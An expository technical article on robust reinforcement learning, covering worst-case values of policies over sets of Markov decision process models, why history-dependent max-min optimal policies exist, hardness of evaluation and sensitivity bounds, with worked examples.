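# Worst-case values and max-min policy optimisation over history-dependent policies in robust reinforcement learning

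## Decision problems, policies and sets of possible models

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to act well when the available description of the environment may be wrong. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions, collects rewards and learns a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as it can. It usually learns in a simulator or from a log of past decisions, and people then use the rule somewhere else. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts from the mismatch between the two settings, which arises because simulators leave things out and conditions shift after training. Statistical error causes similar trouble. If a hospital uses a few hundred records to estimate how patients respond to a treatment, a different few hundred would have produced somewhat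 different estimates.

Suppose an agent knows only that its environment belongs to some set of possible models. The robust approach is to score each policy by its expected return in the model where that return is lowest, and to choose the policy with the highest score. The terms needed to state this precisely come mostly from the theory of Markov decision processes.

### Markov decision processes

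A finite Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions. In each period t = 0, 1, 2, … the decision maker observes the current state s and picks an action a. The process then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s,a,s′) and yields a reward r(s,a,s′). The table P of these probabilities is called the transition kernel, or the model. The first state comes from a starting distribution p₀. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

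Since the process never stops, the rewards need weights that keep their sum finite. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward of period t by γᵗ. The return of a policy π (a rule for picking actions) in the model P is the expected discounted sum

R(π,P) = E[ r(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ r(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ² r(s₂,a₂,s₃) + … ],

where the expectation averages over the randomness of the transitions and over any randomness in the policy itself. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ) in size, which is 10 for γ = 0.9, and everything after the first H periods contributes at most γᴴ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 the whole future beyond the first 50 periods is worth about 0.05 at most. One can also read 1−γ as the chance that the process ends after any given period, with no reward from then on. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture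 notes on the subject, traces that reading to the original model of the 1950s.

The value function v gives the policy's expected return v(s) from each starting state s. The return R(π,P) is the average of these values, weighted by p₀.

### Policies, with and without memory

At period t, the decision maker has seen the history (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) of all states and actions so far. A history-dependent policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every possible history. This is the widest class of policies and includes the Markov and stationary policies. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time. A stationary policy uses only the current state, so its action probabilities are the same at every visit to that state. Policies in all three classes may randomise. A deterministic policy puts all its probability on one action each time.

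The policy classes differ greatly in size. With three states and two actions, a stationary policy needs only three instructions, while a history-dependent policy needs one for each of the roughly 181 million histories possible by period 10. Randomising also has a practical drawback, since, as Grand-Clément remarks, a treatment rule that chooses at random can be hard to explain to the people who must apply it.

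When the model is known, none of this extra machinery earns anything. Some stationary deterministic policy attains the highest return that any history-dependent policy can reach, and it does so for every starting distribution at once, a property that bears the name uniform optimality. Its value function is the only solution of the Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s,a,s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ],

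with the sum running over next states s′. In each state the policy takes an action that attains the maximum. The reason memory has no value here is that two histories ending in the same state face the same odds from then on, so whatever is best after one of them is also best after the other.

That reasoning depends on knowing P. If P is uncertain, two histories that end in the same state may provide different evidence about which model is true, and a policy with memory can sometimes use this difference to perform better.

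### Uncertainty sets

The uncertainty set U is the set of models against which a policy is to be safeguarded. Estimating one model from data and optimising for it as if it were exact is risky. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, explains that small errors in single transition probabilities can accumulate along a path through the process until both the values and the apparently best policy are wrong.

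Intervals around observed frequencies give the simplest set built from data. Suppose that someone has taken action a in state s 100 times and has landed in s′ on 60 of them, which makes the estimate of P(s,a,s′) 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, turns this into an interval. For N trials and a tolerated error rate δ, its half-width is

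√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

the formula in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). With N = 100 and δ = 0.05 the half-width is 0.136, and the interval runs from 0.464 to 0.736. Four times as many trials would halve it. The Clopper–Pearson method, which works from the binomial distribution itself, gives 0.497 to 0.697 on the same data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) relies on that method in all its experiments because its intervals are typically the tighter of the two.

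A model has many entries, though, and a 5% risk of error on each one accumulates. The usual remedy is to split the tolerated error among the entries. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides δ by the number of combinations of state, action and next state. With three states and two actions, there are 18 combinations, and the Hoeffding half-width in the example grows from 0.136 to 0.181. The set U then contains every model whose entries lie inside their intervals and whose probabilities sum to 1 for each state and action.

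With the wider intervals, the true model lies in U with probability at least 95%. Whenever it does, every policy's true expected return is at least as high as its lowest expected return over U. This holds for all policies at once, including any chosen after looking at the data. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so a single run can still return less.

An uncertainty set can come from counting transitions, but it can also come from an engineer having two simulators and not knowing which is right, in which case U has two members. Either way, each member of U is one fixed table of probabilities, which amounts to assuming that the real environment is a Markov decision process on the same states and actions. Wang and colleagues stress that this assumption is a modelling choice, and that it is doubtful where hidden variables influence the transitions.

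With U in place, the robust problem is to find

sup over π of inf over P in U of R(π,P),

where π ranges over all history-dependent policies. It is common to picture the infimum as the move of an adversary, an imagined opponent who sees the policy and picks the model that hurts it most.

The formula uses "sup" and "inf" rather than "max" and "min" because a best policy or a worst model need not exist. The infimum of a set of numbers is the largest number that none of them falls below, and it is the minimum if it belongs to the set. For example, suppose a process gives a reward of 1 with probability p in every period, and p is known only to be greater than 0. The return is p/(1−γ), and its infimum over the possible values of p is 0. No permitted p gives a return of 0, so there is no worst model. Similarly, the supremum is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds, and it is the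 maximum only if it belongs to the set. When U is finite, the infimum is always a minimum. There are infinitely many policies, however, so determining whether one of them attains the supremum requires an argument.

### Origins of the problem

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, formulated the max-min problem, an optimistic max-max version and a Bayesian one. For the first two they adapted policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They left open where the set of models should come from. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the set by linear inequalities, which suit statistical confidence limits. Two articles of 2005 shaped much of the field as it is now. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov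 Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that robustness requires almost no extra computation for sets based on likelihood or entropy. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the report behind the other article, proved that the main results for known models carry over when the set is rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but objected that their 2002 technical report had not shown that its recursion yields the robust value; their 2005 article derives the algorithm from a duality theorem. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, built a confidence region from an observed history and computed the policy with the best worst case over that region, which gives the kind of guarantee described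 above. According to Grand-Clément, the same article proved that for general uncertainty sets the best policy may have to depend on the history.

### The two-model example

Most of the questions that follow arise in an environment with just three states. Grand-Clément uses this environment throughout the notes and adapted the argument about memory from an example by Wang and colleagues. The process begins in a start state, where the decision maker has two actions. One leads to a good state, which has a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, which has a reward of 0. The start state also has a reward of 0. From either the good or the bad state, the process returns directly to the start, whatever the decision maker does.

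The agent does not know which of two actions leads to the good state. In the model with parameter p, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1−p, while action 2 leads to the good state with probability 1−p and to the bad state with probability p. The uncertainty set contains only the models p = 1, where action 1 always leads to the good state, and p = 0, where action 2 does. Because the same p governs both actions, neither model has both actions leading to the bad state.

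Only the choice in the start state matters, so a single number describes a stationary policy: the probability x of playing action 1 there. On each visit to the start state, the chance that the next state is the good one is

q = xp + (1−x)(1−p).

The values of the three states then satisfy

v(good) = 1 + γ v(start),

v(bad) = γ v(start),

v(start) = γ [ q v(good) + (1−q) v(bad) ].

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives v(start) = γq + γ² v(start), and therefore

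R(π,P) = v(start) = γ/(1−γ²) × [ xp + (1−x)(1−p) ].

Adding up the rewards directly gives the same result. A reward can arrive only in periods 1, 3, 5 and so on, each time with probability q, so the expected return is q(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = qγ/(1−γ²). For γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the good state on every trip (q = 1) has a return of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74.

| Stationary policy | Return if p = 1 | Return if p = 0 |
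|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 (x = 1) | 4.74 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.7 | 3.32 | 1.42 |
| Either action with probability 1/2 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Always action 2 (x = 0) | 0 | 4.74 |

If p were known, one of the two deterministic policies would earn the full 4.74. With p unknown, each of them risks earning nothing. The returns in the two models add up to 4.74 for every x, so changing x only moves return from one model to the other. The formula covers only stationary policies. A policy with memory can also use the outcome of the first trip, which reveals the true model.

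## The worst-case value of a fixed policy

The pessimistic value of a policy π is the lowest expected return it can have in the uncertainty set:

W(π) = inf over P in U of R(π,P).

This number is also called the "worst-case value". It depends on the policy, the set U and the starting distribution. Adding models to U can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

In the two-model example, a stationary policy that plays action 1 in the start state with probability x returns 4.74x if p = 1 and 4.74(1−x) if p = 0, so its pessimistic value is 4.74 times the smaller of x and 1−x. For x = 0.8, the two returns are 3.79 and 0.95, so the pessimistic value is 0.95. The policy x = 0.5 guarantees 2.37, but it returns 1.42 less than x = 0.8 if p = 1. The worst model depends on the policy. It is p = 0 when x is above 1/2 and p = 1 when x is below 1/2, and both models give the same return when x = 1/2.

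Sometimes it is enough to know the worst case of a given policy. In *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, Goh, Bayati and colleagues compared two fixed screening programmes for colorectal cancer, colonoscopy every ten years and a yearly stool test. For each programme they computed the lowest and highest values of several outcomes over a set of plausible transition probabilities. Colonoscopy led to between 938 and 1,062 diagnoses of early-stage cancer per 100,000 people, and the stool test to between 1,270 and 1,896, so colonoscopy is better on this measure whichever plausible model is true. For cancers that had spread to distant organs, the best estimate was lower for the stool test (211) than for colonoscopy (266). But the range was 186 to 274 for the stool test and 247 to 294 for colonoscopy, and because these overlap, we cannot tell from them which programme is better.

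### When a worst model exists

A worst model for π is a member of U in which the return equals W(π). Whether one exists depends on how R(π,P) varies with P. The discount factor makes this dependence easy to study, because it lets us cut the process off after finitely many periods.

Let R_H(π,P) be the expected discounted sum of the first H rewards. It equals the sum, over all possible histories of H steps, of the product of the probabilities along the history times its discounted reward. For a fixed policy, this is a polynomial in the entries of P, so it is continuous in P. Memory in the policy changes only the coefficients. The rewards after the first H contribute at most r_max γᴴ/(1−γ) in absolute value, where r_max is the largest absolute reward, and this bound is the same for all policies and models.

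For any tolerance ε, we can choose H so large that the later rewards amount to at most ε/3 in every model. If P′ is close enough to P, then R_H(π,P′) is within ε/3 of R_H(π,P). The returns R(π,P) and R(π,P′) then differ by at most ε, because the later rewards under P, the change in R_H and the later rewards under P′ each contribute at most ε/3. So R is continuous in the model.

The same kind of counting gives a rough bound on how fast the return changes with the model. Suppose that, for each state and action, the absolute differences between the two models' next-state probabilities sum to at most d. The probabilities of histories with t+1 transitions then differ by at most (t+1)d in total, and summing over the periods bounds the difference in return by r_max d/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 100. Shifting a probability of 0.001 from one next state to another for every state and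 action makes d = 0.002, so with rewards between −1 and 1 the return changes by at most 0.2.

By Weierstrass's theorem, a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its minimum. Models are finite tables of numbers between 0 and 1, so U is compact exactly when it is closed, meaning that no sequence of models in U converges to a model outside it. So if U is compact, every policy has a worst model in U, as Grand-Clément notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and this includes policies with memory.

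A policy can lack a worst model when U is defined by strict conditions, such as a requirement that every outcome have positive probability. This happened in the earlier example, where the probability of a reward was known only to be greater than 0. Confidence intervals do not cause this problem because they contain their endpoints. When limit models are missing, adding them to U leaves every pessimistic value unchanged, because a policy's value is continuous in the model.

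Without discounting, the gap can matter a great deal. Suppose a process starts in a state with no reward, leaves it with probability p in each period, and then stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per period. With γ = 0.9, the return is 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which tends to 0 as p does. The infimum over all positive p is therefore 0, and including p = 0 does not change it. The long-run average reward per period, however, is 1 for every positive p and 0 for p = 0, so adding this one limit model lowers the worst case from 1 to 0.

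### One worst return, or a worst value for each state

Many papers define worst-case performance state by state. For example, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) defines the robust value of a policy at state s, written w(s) here, as the policy's minimum value from s over the models. The minimum is taken separately for each state, so different states may have different worst models, whereas W(π) requires a single model for the whole starting distribution.

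Suppose one unknown parameter p, anywhere between 0 and 1, affects two states. The policy's value is p from state a and 1−p from state b. The worst value from a is 0, at p = 0, and the worst value from b is also 0, at p = 1. If the process starts in a or b with probability 1/2 each, its return is

½ p + ½ (1−p) = ½

for every p. The pessimistic value is therefore 1/2, although both statewise values are 0. No model is bad in both states at once.

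The average of the w(s), weighted by the starting distribution, is a lower bound on W(π), because no model gives a state a value below that state's minimum. The bound is exact if a single model is worst from every state. This holds in the two-model example, because only the transitions out of the start state are uncertain. For x = 0.8, the lowest possible values are 0.95 from the start state, 1.85 from the good state and 0.85 from the bad state, and the model p = 0 gives all three.

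It would be a mistake to think that the difficulty disappears once the process has a known first state. Add a state that leads to a or b with equal probability and has no reward itself. With γ = 0.9 its value is 0.45 in every model, while a calculation that works backwards from the statewise minima gives 0. Goh and colleagues proved that such backward calculation can only err on the low side: it gives a lower bound for any set, and the exact minimum when the rows of the transition table vary independently.

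The phrase "the worst-case value function" is also ambiguous. A policy has only one pessimistic value, but several models may attain it, and their value functions may differ in states that the process never reaches. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the policy moves from the first state straight to a state with a constant reward of 1/2. With γ = 0.9 the return is 4.5 in every model, so every model is a worst model. The uncertain parameter p′ affects only a second state, which the process never visits under this policy. The value of that state is 4.5 × (1−2p′), which ranges from 4.5 to −4.5 depending on the model.

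In that example, the value function with p′ = 1 is the lowest of these, but with the shared parameter there is no lowest one. If the starting state is a or b with equal probability, every p is a worst model, with value function (p, 1−p). None of these pairs is lowest in both states, and the vector of statewise minima, (0, 0), is not the value function of any model in the set.

### Why evaluation can be hard

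If U is a short list of models and the policy is stationary, one can find the worst-case value by solving a system of linear equations for each model and taking the lowest return. An infinite set requires a search, and checking only the extreme models may not be enough, as Grand-Clément points out in an exercise. For example, suppose a first state leads to a left state with probability p and to a right state with probability 1−p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. The left state then gives a reward of 1 with probability p, and the right state gives a reward of 1 with probability 1−p. The chance of a reward is p² + (1−p)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 but only 1/2 when p is 1/2.

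When there are many such parameters and constraints tie them together, the search can be NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. One NP-hard problem is to decide whether a network of one-way links has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Goh and colleagues showed that a method that could always find the worst-case return of a fixed policy could also solve this problem.

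Their construction turns a network with N nodes into a decision process with N states. There is only one action, so there is only one policy to evaluate. The process starts at node 1 and earns a reward of 1 at each visit there and 0 at every other node. The uncertainty set contains every transition table that uses only the network's links and in which the probabilities out of each node sum to 1, as they must, and the probabilities into each node also sum to 1. These conditions are all linear, so the set is a convex polytope, which is among the simplest kinds of infinite uncertainty set.

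The adversary wants node 1 to come up as rarely and as late as possible. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can make the process follow it with certainty. Rewards then arrive in periods 0, N, 2N and so on, and the return is

1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1−γᴺ).

The proof shows in three steps that no table in the set gives a lower return and that only a Hamiltonian cycle makes this return possible.

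1. Because the probabilities into each node sum to 1, the process spends equal shares of its time, in the long run, in all the nodes it can reach from node 1. If there are m such nodes, the average time between visits to node 1 is m, which is at most N. The k-th return to node 1 thus happens after km periods on average.

2. Let T be the random time of the k-th return. Its expected discounted reward is E[γᵀ]. The function γᵀ is convex in T, so by Jensen's inequality this expectation is at least γ raised to the average of T, that is γᵏᵐ, which in turn is at least γᵏᴺ. Adding up over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives a return of at least 1/(1−γᴺ).

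3. The return equals this bound only if both inequalities hold with equality. That requires m = N and no randomness in the return times, so the process must come back to node 1 after exactly N periods, every time. The table may still contain random transitions. By a theorem of Birkhoff, though, it is a weighted average of tables without randomness, each of which sends every node to a different one and uses only permitted links. If in one of these the loop through node 1 had fewer than N nodes, the process would have a positive chance of following that loop and coming back early. So the loop has N nodes, and it is a Hamiltonian cycle.

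The last step follows Grand-Clément's version; Goh and colleagues instead trace the route backwards from node 1, one period at a time.

A four-node network with links 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→4, 4→3 and 4→1 illustrates the second step. The conditions leave one free number, the probability c of going from 2 back to 1, which must equal the probability of going from 4 back to 3. With c = 0, the process follows the Hamiltonian cycle 1, 2, 3, 4, and the return is 2.91 for γ = 0.9. With c = 1/2, the average time between visits to node 1 is still four periods, but some visits come after two periods and others after six or more. Because of discounting, the earlier visits raise the return more than the later ones lower it, and the return is 3.13. With c = 1, the process alternates between nodes 1 and 2, and the return is 5.26.

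Without the condition on the probabilities into each node, the adversary can send the process from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 3, so that it never reaches node 1 again and the return is only 1. This worst case is easy to find because the choice at one node no longer restricts the choice at another. Grand-Clément observes that the return depends on the policy and on the model in much the same way, yet the best policy for a fixed model is easy to find. This is because a policy can combine any choice in one state with any choice in another, while a general uncertainty set does not allow the adversary to do so.

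Approximating the worst-case value to high precision is also hard. According to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), unless P = NP, no algorithm can evaluate a stationary policy to within ε over every polytope in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). This does not rule out slower algorithms. The result also concerns a class of sets, so it need not apply to a particular one. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point about another hardness proof, which uses sets with many linear constraints. The sets studied in that paper have only one constraint, on the total deviation from a central model.

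### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset and cannot gather more, uses the word "pessimism" for a different operation. Jin, Yang and Wang introduced pessimistic value iteration in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). Programs that can explore often add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried, and this algorithm changes the sign of the bonus. In a discounted version, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the program estimates a single model P̂ from the data and computes

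Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s,a,s′) V(s′) − Γ(s,a).

Here V(s′) is the current estimate of the value from the next state, and Γ(s,a) is a penalty that grows as the data on action a in state s become scarcer. The learned policy therefore avoids actions with little data. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that some of these might have been good. With a suitable penalty, the estimates are, with high probability, lower bounds on the learned policy's true values in every state. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for an algorithm that does not estimate a model.

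A lower bound of this sort need not equal the policy's return in any model, let alone its minimum over a given set. In the two-model example, suppose the data fit both models equally well, so that under P̂ each action leads to the good state with probability 1/2. If the penalty on each action allows for the less favourable model, it must cover the loss when that action always leads to the bad state. This loss is half the difference between the values of the good and bad states, discounted once, or 0.45. The value of the start state then satisfies v = 0.45 + 0.81v − 0.45, so v = 0 for every stationary policy. But the policy x = 1/2 has a pessimistic value of 2.37. The bound is lower because the penalties together account for both actions leading to the bad state, which happens in neither model.

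The two kinds of pessimism coincide if the transitions out of different states vary independently and the penalty in each state equals what the policy would lose there under the worst transitions in U, given the values of the next states. In the example the required penalty is 0.9 × |x − 1/2|. The equation becomes v = 0.45 + 0.81v − 0.9 × |x − 1/2|, whose solutions are 2.37 for x = 1/2 and 0.95 for x = 0.8, as before. Derman and colleagues proved a general result of this form for uncertainty sets made up of a separate ball around a central model for each state. Their penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. A penalty for each action alone is enough only if the transitions for different actions also vary independently. If states share a parameter, as a and b did above, penalties that reproduce the worst case in each state give a worst average of 0, although the true one is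 1/2.

The aims also differ. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2023) replaces penalties with a worst case over a set of models. It first uses a set that contains the true model with high probability, then a smaller set that may exclude it. The smaller set reduces the bound on the data required for the same accuracy by a factor of the number of states divided by 1−γ, which is 1,000 for 100 states and γ = 0.9. It is good enough because an offline learner wants a high return in the one true model, so the worst case only has to be very nearly a lower bound on the true value. In the robust problem, the worst case over U is itself the objective, so removing plausible models from U changes the problem.

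## The best worst-case value and why a policy attains it

We can now compare policies by their pessimistic values, or guarantees, and look for the highest. The robust optimal value of U is

V*(U) = sup over π of W(π),

where π ranges over all history-dependent policies. In the two-model example it is 4.29 for γ = 0.9. A policy reaches this value if it picks its first action at random and then always plays the action that the first outcome has shown to be right. (The next section works this out.) No stationary policy guarantees more than 2.37.

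Mathematicians usually call a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. For the robust problem, these properties need separate treatment, and the first step is to check that V*(U) is finite. It is finite if U is nonempty, because every return lies between −r_max/(1−γ) and r_max/(1−γ), so the infimum and the supremum do too.

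An optimal policy need not be unique. In the two-model example this is harmless, because actions in the good and bad states have no effect, so infinitely many policies share the highest guarantee. But suppose there is a single decision and two models, where action 1 earns 1 in both models and action 2 earns 1 in one model and 2 in the other. Every policy then has a pessimistic value of 1 and is therefore optimal, although action 2 is never worse than action 1 and is sometimes better. Selecting action 2 requires an additional rule, such as choosing the optimal policy with the highest return in a best-estimate model.

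### Why some policy attains the supremum

When the sets of states and actions are finite, some policy attains the best worst-case value V*(U), as Grand-Clément proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. This needs proof because a supremum is not always attained. For example, if a decision maker could name any positive whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n, the supremum would be 1, but no choice would attain it. The paper's proof uses general theorems of topology, but we can carry it out with sequences.

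1. Number the histories. Each period has finitely many, so a single list h₁, h₂, h₃, … can contain all histories of every length.

2. Write each policy as a list of distributions. At each history, a policy picks a point in a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the actions. (With two actions, this is just the interval from 0 to 1.) The choice at one history does not restrict the choice at another, so the set of policies is a product of simplices, one for each history.

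3. Show that this set is compact. Let a sequence of policies converge to π if, at each fixed history, the action probabilities converge to those of π. Any sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges at h₁, because a simplex is closed and bounded. Part of that subsequence also converges at h₂, part of that part at h₃, and so on. Now take the first policy of the first subsequence, the second policy of the second, and so on. The resulting sequence converges at every history. Tychonoff's theorem gives compactness for any product of compact sets, even one with uncountably many factors.

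4. Show that the return is continuous in the policy. The last section's argument for models also works here, because the first H rewards depend on the action probabilities at only finitely many histories. So for each fixed model P, if policies πₙ converge to π, then R(πₙ,P) converges to R(π,P).

5. Show that a limit policy guarantees at least the limit of the guarantees. Suppose that πₙ converges to π and W(πₙ) converges to a number w. For every P in U, W(πₙ) is at most R(πₙ,P), which converges to R(π,P). So w ≤ R(π,P) for every P in U, and hence w ≤ W(π). This property is called upper semicontinuity, and every infimum of continuous functions has it.

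6. Take policies whose pessimistic values converge to V*(U). By compactness, some subsequence converges to a policy π*. By upper semicontinuity, W(π*) is at least V*(U), and by definition it cannot be more. So π* attains the supremum.

The proof depends on defining convergence of policies at each history separately. Let πₙ play action 1 before period n and action 2 from then on. At each fixed history these policies converge to "always action 1", and discounting makes the differences from period n on negligible as n grows. If we instead required uniform convergence over all histories, any two of these policies would be as far apart as possible, so no subsequence would converge and the set of policies would not be compact.

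The uncertainty set U is used only in the fifth step, which deals with one model at a time, so U need not be compact or convex. The earlier example, where a reward has a positive but otherwise unknown probability, has an optimal policy even though it has no worst model. This is possible because the set of history-dependent policies contains all its limits, while U need not.

The proof does not show how much memory π* needs or how to find it. It also assumes a fixed starting distribution, and a different one may require a different policy. Even a stationary optimal policy can have irrational probabilities, which a program that stores probabilities as fractions can only approximate. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 and 1, γ = 1/2 and one unknown parameter p between 0 and 1. The worst p is always 0 or 1. A policy that plays action 1 with probability x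 in the first state returns 4(1−x)/(2−x) if p = 0 and 2x/(1+x) if p = 1. The smaller of these returns is highest where the two are equal, so the best stationary policy has x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732.

### Policies that come within ε of the optimum

A policy is ε-optimal if its pessimistic value is at least V*(U) − ε. For every ε > 0, some ε-optimal policy is stationary from a certain period H onwards. To construct one, follow an optimal policy before period H and any stationary policy afterwards. In every model, the expected rewards before period H stay the same. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and the lowest possible reward. The later rewards then change the return by at most Δγᴴ/(1−γ). Since this holds in every model, the pessimistic value falls by no more than that. The loss is at most ε if

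H ≥ ln( Δ / ((1−γ)ε) ) / ln(1/γ).

For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 65.6, so 66 periods are enough. Rewards between −1 and 1 require 73 periods. With rewards between 0 and 1, making ε ten times smaller adds about 22 periods, and raising γ to 0.99 instead increases the number from 66 to 917.

We can check this in the two-model example. Suppose we change the optimal policy so that, from period 66 on, it ignores its history and always plays action 1. If p = 0, it earns nothing from period 67 onwards, instead of 0.9⁶⁷/0.19, or 0.0045. If p = 1, it loses nothing. Its pessimistic value therefore falls by 0.0045, less than half of what the bound allows.

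As Grand-Clément remarks, the construction is not very practical, because H grows without limit as ε shrinks. Before period H, the policy may also need a separate instruction for every history. With three states and two actions, there are about 10⁵¹ histories at period 65 alone.

Policies that eventually stop using new observations can come arbitrarily close to V*(U) but may never reach it. In a noisier version of the two-model example, the right action leads to the good state with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. Each trip now provides only weak evidence, and no finite number of trips settles which model is true. An optimal policy plays the action favoured by the evidence so far and picks at random when the evidence is balanced. By symmetry, it has the same return in both models, and no policy has a higher average over the two. A policy that commits to one action at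 some fixed period, however late, ignores later evidence that would sometimes favour the other action, so its average return is slightly lower. Its pessimistic value cannot exceed that average and is therefore below V*(U).

### How much the value changes when the set changes

People build uncertainty sets from estimates, so V*(U) would be of little use if a slight change in U could change it a lot. Let d again be the distance between two models P and P′, defined as the largest total difference between their next-state probabilities for any state and action. Replacing P with P′ one step at a time gives a slightly better bound than the last section's r_max d/(1−γ)² and shows where the factors come from.

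Suppose that the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the two-model example. Run any history-dependent policy π in a process that uses P′ for the first k transitions and P for all later ones. For k = 0 the return is R(π,P), and as k grows it tends to R(π,P′). Raising k by one changes a single transition, the one from period k to period k+1. Everything before that transition has the same distribution as before, and everything after it still follows P. So the swap matters only through the continuation value, the expected discounted sum of rewards from period k+1 on, given the history and the next state. This value is at most r_max/(1−γ) in size. Changing the next-state probabilities by d in total therefore changes its expectation by at most r_max d/(1−γ), and discounting it to period 0 multiplies this by γᵏ⁺¹. Adding up over all k gives

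|R(π,P) − R(π,P′)| ≤ γ r_max d/(1−γ)².

One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how much future reward depends on a single transition, and the other how many transitions can go wrong. If the reward also depends on the next state, each swap also affects the present reward, and the γ in the numerator disappears. The policy's memory does not matter, because the continuation value may depend on the whole history.

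In reinforcement learning, results of this kind go by the name of the simulation lemma. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also splits the error into one part for each period. For rewards between 0 and 1, the usual bound is γd/(2(1−γ)²), half of the one above, since only the spread of the continuation values matters. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is far too high when d is large. It counts a new error of d in every period, as if probability that had already gone astray could go astray again. They instead tracked the overlap between the state distributions in the two models, which after t periods is still at least (1−d/2)ᵗ. This leads to the bound

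(γd/2) / [ (1−γ)(1−γ+γd/2) ].

| Distance d | Simulation lemma, γ = 0.9 | Bound from the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 3.10 |
| 0.5 | 22.50 | 6.92 |

The bound of 22.50 is useless, since returns cannot differ by more than 10. The overlap bound cannot be improved, because the returns in two models can differ by exactly that amount. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 in every period. In one model the process never leaves this state, while in the other it moves with probability d/2 per period to a state that gives no reward. Lobel and Parr prove the result for stationary policies, but the same argument covers policies with memory if we treat the whole history as the state.

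To compare two uncertainty sets, we can use their Hausdorff distance. It is at most d if each model in either set has models in the other at a distance of at most d, or above d by as little as we like. Write L for γ r_max/(1−γ)². For any policy π and any P′ in U′, choose such a nearby model P in U. Then

R(π,P′) ≥ R(π,P) − Ld ≥ W(π) − Ld,

where W(π) is the pessimistic value over U. This holds for every P′ in U′, so the pessimistic value over U′ is at most Ld lower than the one over U. Exchanging the two sets gives the same bound in the other direction. Since no policy's pessimistic value moves by more than Ld, neither does the highest one:

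|V*(U) − V*(U′)| ≤ Ld.

The argument also shows that if the true model lies outside U but within d of a member of U, an optimal policy for U still achieves a value of at least V*(U) − Ld.

We can use the bound to replace an infinite set with a finite one. If p can take any value from 0 to 1 in the two-model environment, we keep only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. Every p is within 0.005 of one of these, so d = 0.01. For rewards between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma then shows that the robust optimal value changes by at most 0.45. This bound is cautious, since moving p by 0.005 changes the return of a stationary policy by at most 0.024.

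The optimal policy can still change abruptly. If one action guarantees a value of 1 and another guarantees slightly less, a small change in U can reverse their order. The policy that was optimal for U is still within 2Ld of the optimum for U′, because its guarantee and the optimal value each change by at most Ld.

These results all rely on discounting. In an earlier example with the long-run average reward, adding a single limit model to the set lowered the worst-case value from 1 to 0, although the Hausdorff distance between the sets before and after was 0. According to *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), a policy's worst-case value can also oscillate faster and faster as γ approaches 1, even if the set stays the same.

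### What changes with continuous states

With finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded and the histories can be listed one by one. With infinitely many actions, even a single decision may have no best action, as in the earlier example of choosing a whole number n with payoff 1 − 1/n. Unbounded rewards can make the value infinite. If the reward doubles every period and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted rewards grow like 1.8ᵗ.

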